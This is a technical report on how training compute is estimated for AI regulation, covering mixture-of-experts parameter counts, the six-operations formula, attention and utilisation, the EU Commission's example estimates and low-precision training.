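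The lower figure is correct because the active parameter count includes every expert in proportion to its use. The 256 selectable experts in each layer have 654 billion parameters in total across all layers, and each expert processes 1/32 of the tokens on average. That fraction of 654 billion is about 20 billion, which is also the total for the eight experts selected in each layer, summed across all layers. The higher figure would be correct only if every expert had processed all 14.8 trillion tokens, but the average expert processed about 460 billion.

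DeepSeek's 2026 models are sparser, meaning they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third, which DeepSeek released with open weights in September.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | FLOP from active count | FLOP from total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
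| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26, without the lookup tables |

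All four models are below 10^25 FLOP when training compute is calculated from active parameters, and above it when calculated from total parameters. Using total parameters would also put V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash above the thresholds in California and South Korea.

The estimate for V4-Pro is only 3% below the European threshold and covers only pre-training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. If the later training that counts towards the cumulative total exceeded 3 × 10^23 FLOP, V4-Pro is above the threshold.

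V4.1-Flash has 8 billion active parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when generating text, because most prompt tokens skip nearly all the computation in the upper half of its 40 layers. In training, the model must make a prediction at every point in the text, so the higher count is probably the right one for calculating training compute. A developer who used the lower count would report 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what the higher count gives.

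### What the Commission and its advisers tell providers

The European Commission's six-operations formula, which uses the total parameter count, covers only "some dense large language models". The guidelines give no formula for mixture-of-experts models. Applying the dense formula to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

A more general rule in the same annex gives the right answer. It defines training compute as the number of passes through the model during training multiplied by the number of operations in each pass. An idle expert performs no operations, so it adds no compute. The Commission also expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and for models as sparse as these, any estimate based on total parameters would fall far outside that margin.

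*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the JRC compute report, recommends counting only active parameters in the formula, and treats chips that skip zero-valued parameters in the same way. An estimate based on chip time needs no adjustment, because idle experts take up no computing time. Outside AI regulation, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, also substitutes active for total parameters, then adds a correction for the overhead of routing.

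The Commission could remove the ambiguity with one sentence, but it would also have to define "active". *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) excludes embeddings from the active count, while other researchers include them. For DeepSeek-V3, excluding both the embedding table and the output layer would lower the estimate by about 5%. That is much less than the factor of 18, but more than the gap between V4-Pro and the threshold.

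### Whether the active count understates capability

Sparse models usually outperform dense models trained with the same compute, which makes compute a less reliable guide to ability.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models and used the results to predict how much compute a dense model needs to match a given sparse one. To check the prediction, they trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model had 17.5 billion, of which 0.85 billion were active, and it performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute (5 × 10^21 FLOP against 3.7 × 10^22). The sparse models' compute advantage grew as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget rose.

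Much of the gain comes from the parameters that a given token doesn't use. Li and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs in which they held the number of active parameters constant and varied the number and size of the experts. Performance kept improving up to the highest ratio they tried, at which the model had 128 times as many expert parameters as each token used. Only their smallest models did not outperform dense ones, apparently because those models had too little training data.

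Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, reached a similar result at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion parameters. For any fixed number of operations, the sparsest model in their range had the lowest predicted error. They found a limit to useful sparsity only when they accounted for the hardware. Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, partly because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, so a cluster completes fewer useful operations in the same time. A FLOP threshold does not measure this inefficiency, so a developer could stay below 10^25 FLOP and still gain capability by adding experts, provided it had the memory and network capacity for them.

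The size of the advantage depends on the task. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) reports that dense image generators needed between 1.7 and 2.0 times the compute to match sparse ones, a much smaller gain than Ant Group's. Among language tasks, recall benefits more than reasoning. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained families of models on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it helped at first but then lowered scores, even though the error on the training text kept falling. Models with more active parameters did better on these problems. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when the models were run removed the difference.

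This is the best argument that active parameters are the relevant measure, at least for reasoning, but it may not apply to the largest models. Nakamura's team trained every model on the same amount of text, so each added expert left less text per parameter. Reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per total parameter. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 and V4-Pro about 21, so neither seems to have more experts than its training data could support. The two V4 models fit the distinction between recall and reasoning. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash was weaker on knowledge than V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many total parameters, but performed about as well on reasoning when allowed to run longer. V4-Pro also has more active parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of total and active parameters.

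For DeepSeek-V3, the effect may be large enough to matter legally. It uses 3.5% of its experts for each token, close to the 3.1% in Ant Group's test. If the sevenfold advantage holds at that scale, a dense model would need about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, more than twice the European threshold. This is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek used over 600 times as much compute as Ant Group did for its sparse model. DeepSeek's own tests also suggest that dense models need more compute. The base version of V3 scored 87.1 on MMLU and 61.6 on a mathematics test, against 84.4 and 49.0 for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much compute as V3. Better data and training methods probably account for part of V3's lead.

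So the active count measures operations correctly but makes a sparse model look less capable than it is. The total would overstate its capability: Ant Group's sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters but performed like a dense model with about 6 billion. Newer designs make the total even less informative. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's base version roughly matches V4-Pro's base version in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third of the parameters. In *JTok* (2026), adding lookup tables to mixture-of-experts models gave the same prediction error with 35% less compute, because the tables add parameters but almost no arithmetic.

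The AI Act also gives little basis for estimating training compute from total parameters, because its threshold covers computation "used for" training, and such an estimate would include operations that never took place. The Commission can still designate an unusually capable sparse model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

### Models that reuse their layers

A looped model, by contrast, performs more computation than a standard model with the same number of stored parameters, because it passes each token through the same layers several times. Developers use this design to save memory.

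*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) compares a 16-layer model with an 8-layer model that runs through its layers twice. It counts stored parameters once and active parameters once for every pass. The formula for training compute uses the active count. By that count, the two models perform the same number of operations per token, although the looped model stores half as many layers.

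Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 0.9 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and runs all its layers four times for each token. Counting each stored parameter once per token gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. The model actually uses each parameter four times per token, so the real figure is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, above the criterion. Erben and colleagues warn of the same problem with image models that apply one set of parameters to every part of a picture, because their computation depends on both the picture's size and the parameter count.

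The extra passes improve a model, but by less than the same number of new layers would. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped mixture-of-experts models, cites an estimate that running a block of layers r times is equivalent to having r^0.46 separate blocks. By that estimate, four passes require as much computation as four separate blocks but are equivalent to only about 1.9. Lee and colleagues likewise found that dense looped models had higher prediction errors than ordinary ones with equal compute, although their average scores on a set of benchmarks were the same.

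Combining loops with experts works better, because the router can choose different experts on the second pass. In *SMELT*, looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute than ordinary mixture-of-experts models with nearly the same total parameters and computation per token. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to what a looped model can do, and a much better one than its stored size. To estimate compute, the developer has to know the number of passes, or the average number if it varies from token to token.

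### What "parameters" should mean in a law

A law that counts parameters should use the total, counting each stored parameter once, because training adjusts every expert. The total is also fixed when training ends, and anyone who has the model's files can check it. The active count depends on how the model is run. V4.1-Flash has one active count for reading and another for writing, and in many models an operator can change the number of experts used per token by editing a setting, though this usually lowers quality.

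The choice between counting total and active parameters affects both legal texts that mention parameters. Recital 98 of the EU AI Act uses a figure of one billion. If it means active parameters, Ant Group's sparse test model falls short with 0.85 billion, even though it performs like a dense model with six times the recital's figure. Executive Order 14110 required "at least tens of billions", so a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters qualifies only if total parameters are counted.

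The looped model has 0.9 billion parameters if each stored parameter is counted once, which puts it below the recital's figure despite its heavy computation. That is acceptable if a separate threshold covers training compute, as the Commission's 10^23 criterion does. A workable legal definition of parameter count would be "the number of distinct values that training adjusted, including values that the model does not use for every input".

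## Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways, which the European Commission calls the architecture-based and hardware-based approaches, and the Commission accepts either. In the architecture-based approach, developers multiply the number of operations needed to train the model on one token by the number of tokens. In the hardware-based approach, they use the chips' speed and running time to calculate how many operations the chips performed. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two for well-documented models, but they differ by a factor of ten for one of the Commission's own examples.

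### Where the six operations come from

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. A layer that turns n numbers into m numbers has n × m parameters, one for each pair of an input and an output. To calculate an output, the program multiplies every input by the parameter for that pair and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Developers call this step the forward pass.

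In training, a backward pass follows. Starting from the error in the model's prediction, the program works back from the last layer to the first, doing two calculations at each layer. To find out how to adjust a parameter, it multiplies the parameter's input by the error at its output and adds the result to a running total. To find the error at the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own adjustments, it multiplies the error at each output by the parameters and adds up the products. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations and the two passes together take 6N. For D tokens of training data, training compute is

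C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters if the model is a mixture of experts. Kaplan and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

The factor of six is slightly too high for the first layer. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, points out that this layer has no layer below it, so the program skips one of the two backward calculations. The formula also omits the final step of updating the parameters, which takes several operations per parameter. But the program does this only once per batch of training text, and a batch for Llama 3.1 405B contained 16 million tokens, so the extra compute per token is negligible.

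### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only operations that involve a parameter. Between the large multiplications, the program does element-wise operations, which are small calculations on each number in a token's list, such as rescaling it. These hardly affect the total. In Llama 3.1 405B, a token's list has 16,384 numbers, so one such step takes perhaps a few tens of thousands of operations, while multiplying by the parameters of a single layer takes more than 6 billion in the forward pass.

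Attention over long texts is a more serious omission. For every token, each attention layer scores the earlier tokens by multiplying lists of numbers together, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. These steps use no parameters, and the work per token grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, derives the number of operations per token for a text of S tokens and a model with L layers of width d (the length of each token's list). Scoring and adding up each take 2Sd operations in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, for a total of 12Sd per layer. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, which on average make up half the text, so the total falls to 6Sd per layer, or 6SdL for the whole model.

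By Kaplan's count, a standard model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters in those layers, which take 72Ld² operations per training token. Attention over texts of S tokens adds a fraction S/12d to the simple formula's estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 4% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% with texts of 131,072. Attention takes a larger share in small models because their layers are narrower. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts it at 18.8% of all operations for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5% for one with 130 million, both trained on texts of 4,096 tokens.

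The European Commission misstates this condition in a footnote to its guidelines, telling providers that they can neglect attention if the model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900, and every useful language model has more parameters than that. Kaplan's condition compares that figure with the width of the model's layers. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, only about 1.5 times 10,900, so the simple formula would miss about 40% of the operations at that length.

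Researchers also disagree about how to count attention once they include it. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 12SdL, without halving it to exclude attention to later tokens. Other developers train on several documents joined end to end and block attention between them, which reduces the amount of text each token can attend to. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training with such blocking, in which attention accounted for only about 2% of the operations.

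These choices also affect scaling laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted scaling laws to the same training runs using three counts of compute: one based on parameters without embeddings, one based on all parameters, and one from a formula that includes attention. The exponent relating prediction error to compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074, depending on the count. A forecast of a model's performance at 10^25 FLOP is therefore reliable only if the forecaster counts operations the same way as whoever fitted the law.

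### Frozen parameters

Six operations per parameter is too many when a developer freezes most of a model and trains only the rest. The program still uses the frozen parameters in the forward pass and carries the error back through the frozen layers to reach the parameters it is training. But it doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen parameters, so each one takes four operations instead of six. Erben and colleagues therefore count, for each token, four operations for every parameter in the model plus two more for every parameter being trained.

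Suppose a developer adds an adapter with 0.5 billion parameters to a frozen model with 70 billion and trains the adapter on 1 billion tokens. The training takes about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting six operations for every parameter would give 4.2 × 10^20, which is about 50% too high. Counting only the adapter's parameters would give 3 × 10^18, about a hundredth of the real figure.

A frozen parameter takes only two operations instead of four when the error doesn't have to travel back through it. This is true of the frozen early layers when a developer trains only the last few layers, and of a frozen image encoder that feeds a language model. An accurate estimate therefore depends on where the frozen parameters are as well as how many there are.

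### Chips, seconds and utilisation

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format used in training. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Epoch AI used this method for Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, because OpenAI had disclosed that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and that the chips had achieved 30% of that speed. Over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

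Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Large training runs fall well short of peak speed because processors wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. Some recent runs are lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pre-training on NVIDIA's B300 chips, 18% once slow periods after restarts are included, and 13.7% for a later stage with texts of about 32,000 tokens. Outsiders seldom have such figures, and when Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models it studied.

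The word "utilisation" also has more than one meaning. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip was busy, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a chip can be busy moving data while doing little arithmetic. The formula needs a measure of arithmetic, usually model FLOPs utilisation, which is the number of operations the model needs per token, multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the chips' combined peak speed. The European Commission asks for the average "GPU utilisation achieved" without specifying which kind. If the chips were busy 90% of the time but model FLOPs utilisation was 40%, a provider who entered 90% would more than double the estimate.

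Model FLOPs utilisation makes it hard to check one method against the other, because developers calculate it using the architecture-based estimate of how many operations the model needs per token. Multiplying the utilisation by the peak speed and the chip time cancels out the hardware figures and leaves operations per token times tokens. If a developer averages utilisation over the whole run, the two methods will always agree, even if the operation count is wrong.

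The two estimates differ if the developer measures utilisation only while training runs smoothly but counts all the chip time. In Beam's case, using 21% instead of 18% would raise the estimate by a sixth. The developer can get a properly independent check by measuring utilisation with the chips' built-in counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes such a measure, which its developers validated on several generations of chips. However, counters record all the arithmetic a chip performs, including some that the Commission tells providers to leave out.

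### Recomputed activations

The program uses the inputs that each layer received in the forward pass to calculate adjustments in the backward pass. These intermediate results, called activations, take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and recompute them when the backward pass reaches their layer. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass and raises the total by a third, from 6N to 8N operations per token.

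*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes two measures of utilisation. Model FLOPs utilisation counts the operations in one forward and one backward pass, regardless of how the developer implements them, while hardware FLOPs utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputing activations. The Commission allows providers to exclude "recomputation of activations to save memory" from cumulative training compute. To exclude it, a provider has to use model FLOPs utilisation or subtract the recomputation.

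The choice of method can decide a model's classification. If one forward and one backward pass for every token come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the model is below the European threshold for systemic risk. With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.07 × 10^25 operations, so an estimate from hardware FLOPs utilisation would put the same model above the threshold. The Commission's exclusion of recomputation is sensible, because recomputation only repeats calculations whose results the program discarded to save memory, and it does not improve the model.

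Developers can avoid most of the extra work by recomputing only part of the attention step, as the 2022 paper recommends. The activations in that part take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. This added 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters. The larger model's measured model FLOPs utilisation was 56.0% and its hardware FLOPs utilisation was 57.0%, a difference that would rarely matter to a regulator.

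### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods on it. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for the training budget.

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count that includes attention, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. They note that Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5%. The attention formula from *CWM* reproduces their figure almost exactly. With 126 layers of width 16,384, attention takes 1.0 × 10^11 operations per token for the shorter texts and 1.6 × 10^12 for the longer ones. The weighted average is 1.8 × 10^11. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, this adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 4.07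 × 10^25. The longer texts account for nearly half of the attention operations.

Erben and colleagues conclude that the simple formula is good enough in most cases. It is good enough for this model, since the detailed count is also uncertain. That count would be 4.3 × 10^25 operations without the halving for later tokens. But Meta also blocked attention between separate documents in the same stretch of text, so the model probably needed somewhat fewer than 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

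The hardware-based estimate starts from Meta's statement that training took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that is enough time for 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta reported model FLOPs utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training, which gives 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula's result would require an average utilisation of only 35%.

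Recomputation is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because Meta trained on the shorter texts without it, and model FLOPs utilisation would exclude it anyway. Perhaps Meta measured utilisation while training was running smoothly, or the chip time includes interruptions and later fine-tuning. Neither possibility affects the model's legal position, because every estimate is about four times the European threshold.

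### The Commission's Model H

The European Commission's calculation for Model H, one of the eight small models behind its 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, depends much more on utilisation. Training took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission multiplied this by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It also assumed 50% utilisation for Model B, the image generator.

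The estimate is directly proportional to the assumed utilisation, so halving one halves the other:

| Assumed utilisation | Model B | Model H | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

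Model B exceeds the Commission's criterion only if utilisation was above about 46%, which is near the top of Epoch AI's typical range. Model H exceeds it at every utilisation in the table and would fall below it only if utilisation was below 8%. The architecture-based estimate suggests that Model H's margin is less comfortable than these figures imply.

The chip time for Model H matches that of Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, for which the simple formula gives only about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, rounds the model's size down to 1 billion parameters and gets 5.4 × 10^22. If the simple formula and the chip time are both right, average utilisation was about 5%, a tenth of what the Commission assumed.

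A utilisation of 5% would be very low for a company that achieved around 40% on a far larger model, so it is more likely that the chips were doing something else for much of the time. Meta also published figures for a sister model with 3.21 billion parameters, trained on up to the same number of tokens. By the simple formula, the sister model needed 2.6 times as many operations, yet it took 460,000 hours, only 24% longer. These figures would fit if each model took roughly 310,000 hours of work unrelated to its size and spent the remaining time on its own training at about a third of peak speed. Two models are too few to establish this, but a third of peak speed is a normal figure.

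The extra work might be running the larger Llama models whose outputs Meta used to train both. But Meta lists 86,000 hours separately for generating such outputs, so the 370,000 hours may not include any of that work. Long training texts would also add attention operations that the simple formula leaves out. Outsiders can't tell what the extra work was without more detail from Meta.

The Commission's figure of 6.5 × 10^23 is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of the computation the chips did while Meta was producing the model. It isn't good evidence of how much computation went into updating the model's own parameters. Even if the figure is a mistake, it has little effect on the 10^23 criterion, because replacing it with the simple formula's result would lower the median of the Commission's eight estimates only from about 1.5 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23.

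### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In a regression, one set of estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.897). In an earlier, smaller comparison, Epoch AI found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

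The R² makes the agreement look closer than it is for regulatory purposes. Training compute varies so much between models that two methods can both rank a tiny model far below a huge one without agreeing closely on the compute of either. The average difference, a factor of 1.4, is more informative. It is enough to move a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, across the European threshold, and a difference one standard deviation above the average is slightly more than a factor of two. The sample may also overstate the agreement, because developers who publish all these details probably keep better records than most. Where a developer reported model FLOPs utilisation, some of the agreement arises because both estimates use the same operation count.

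Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) in their main text, but the harmonic mean in their annex, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so the model would exceed the threshold only if the regulator used the geometric mean.

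Averaging helps if both estimates are imprecise measurements of the same thing, but not in a case like Model H, where the geometric mean of 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP would match neither the compute for the model's own training nor the work the chips did. A large gap is a reason to find out what each estimate includes. Erben and colleagues also suggest checking for errors or omitted training when the estimates diverge significantly.

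### Which method to use

Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it can, because estimates from chip time usually require a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues, who include a co-author of Epoch's original guide, recommend that regulators rely mainly on hardware figures. The disagreement is limited, because Epoch is advising outsiders who have to work from published information, while a provider has its own records of utilisation.

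The case for hardware figures is strongest when training involves more than passing text through a model once. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. It chose each move by searching through many possible continuations. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11. Applying the six-operations formula to the moves in the training data would miss more than 99% of the work. Chip time includes the search without requiring a new formula.

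Hardware figures are also easier for a regulator to obtain and check. Developers often treat a model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets, but they may be more willing to disclose how many chips they used and for how long, and a cloud company that rented out the chips can confirm those figures. Erben and colleagues note that some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they suggest that regulators accept total running time and average utilisation instead of a log for every chip.

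Counting operations works better for planning, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts but can only predict utilisation. It is also the only practical method for work done on someone else's hardware. A developer who pays to use another company's model can count the tokens the model returns but has no access to the chips. The developer still needs to know or guess the model's number of active parameters.

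The main weakness of hardware figures is that they don't separate one activity from another. If a developer uses the same chips for training, evaluation and failed experiments, the total chip time includes all three, even though the Commission lets providers leave out evaluations and some experiments. The problem is worse when two programs share a chip, because current tools can't measure how much each one used. A developer could reserve chips for the work that counts toward the total, but moving data between those chips and the rest might slow training.

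Erben and colleagues advise regulators to avoid the problem by not excluding particular techniques from the definition of cumulative compute. The Commission did exclude several, so counting operations is the better primary method under its guidelines, at least for ordinary pre-training, because a provider can calculate each stage separately and include only the ones that count. Chip time then gives a rough upper limit, which is useful if the utilisation figure comes from the chips' counters. A provider that relies on chip time alone must either record what the chips were doing or accept an estimate that includes work that doesn't legally count.

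## Numerical precision and what counts as one operation

NVIDIA's H100 has about twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore perform up to about twice as many operations in the same time, and regulators have to decide whether each 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

### Number formats and chip speed

Each floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent and a fraction, which holds the significant digits. Shorter formats have fewer bits for the exponent or the fraction, so they cover a narrower range or are less precise. The last column of the table gives the closest value to π (3.14159...) in each format.

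| Format | Bits for sign, exponent and fraction | Closest value to π |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 1, 8, 23 | 3.1415927 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1, 8, 7 | 3.140625 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 3.25 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 3 |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, also stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block of 16 numbers. According to NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the largest number in each block keeps nearly 8-bit precision.

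Chips process shorter numbers faster, partly because they can fetch more of them from memory in the same time, or twice as many if the numbers are half as long. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Erben and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but the actual ratio depends on the chip's design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips process 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit speed, and 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. They process 4-bit numbers at four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

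Developers use both short and longer number formats in training. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 would leave it unchanged. Training constantly adjusts parameters by such small amounts, so the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of them and converts them to a shorter format for the large multiplications. DeepSeek-V3's developers did most of these multiplications in 8 bits, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists several parts that they kept at 16 or 32 bits, including attention, the routers, the embedding table and the output layer.

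### The equal-counting rule

The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because they believe models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at any precision.

The alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits, as some export rules do when they measure chips. If a 16-bit operation counted as one, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations would have a weighted total of 8 × 10^24. That is below the European threshold for systemic risk, but the model is above the threshold under the Commission's rule.

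Counting operations equally at every precision weakens the link between compute and cost. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100 hours in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 3.5 million in 8-bit if utilisation stays the same. A threshold meant to spare smaller developers therefore becomes cheaper to reach as precision falls. Whether this matters depends on how much ability a model loses when it is trained at low precision with the same number of operations.

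### What low precision does to a model

Training in 8-bit precision loses very little accuracy. DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two models, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. After about a trillion tokens, the prediction errors differed by less than 0.25%, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

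Training in 4 bits has a larger effect. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to just over 1.5% near the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% and 62.62%). The 4-bit model did better on school mathematics and worse on coding, where it averaged 56.7 against 59.5.

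In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared an improved 4-bit method with 16-bit training in runs of a trillion tokens. The gap was just under 1.2% for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15% of the network at 16 bits. When every layer of the dense model used 4 bits, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to long runs.

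Prediction error falls so slowly with compute that closing even a 1% gap can take much more compute. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla experiments gives a rough estimate. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, closing a 1.2% gap by enlarging the model and the data together would take about 1.6 times the compute. By that measure, a 4-bit operation is equivalent to about 60% of a 16-bit operation, while weighting by bits would count it as 25%. The same calculation for NVIDIA's longer run gives a factor of about 2.2, close to the factor of two that weighting by bits would apply between 8-bit and 4-bit operations. The benchmark scores suggest a much smaller loss.

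Researchers disagree about whether a larger model can make up for low precision. *QuEST* (2025) and *Quartet* (2025) treat low precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, which a developer can offset by adding more parameters. *QuEST* found 4-bit training better than any higher precision, but based this on the trade-off between error and resource use, not on a comparison at equal numbers of operations.

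Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that part of the error persists however large the model or data set. Their example is a parameter whose ideal value is 0.25 but which the model must round to a whole number. Training pushes the parameter up when it rounds to 0 and down when it rounds to 1. The parameter settles into a cycle, rounding to 1 at one step in four, although 0 would always be the better choice.

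If this is right, low precision hurts models more as they grow, because the persistent error makes up a larger share of their remaining error. Kim and colleagues therefore predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) similarly concludes that the most efficient precision rises with the amount of data. But the largest runs by Kim and colleagues used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the European threshold.

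Counting operations equally at every precision is therefore well supported for 8-bit training. For 4-bit training, it probably somewhat overstates a model's capability. That error seems acceptable in a rule that only triggers closer scrutiny, because any scheme for weighting operations by precision would need revising whenever training methods improved.

### DeepSeek-V3 in chip-hours

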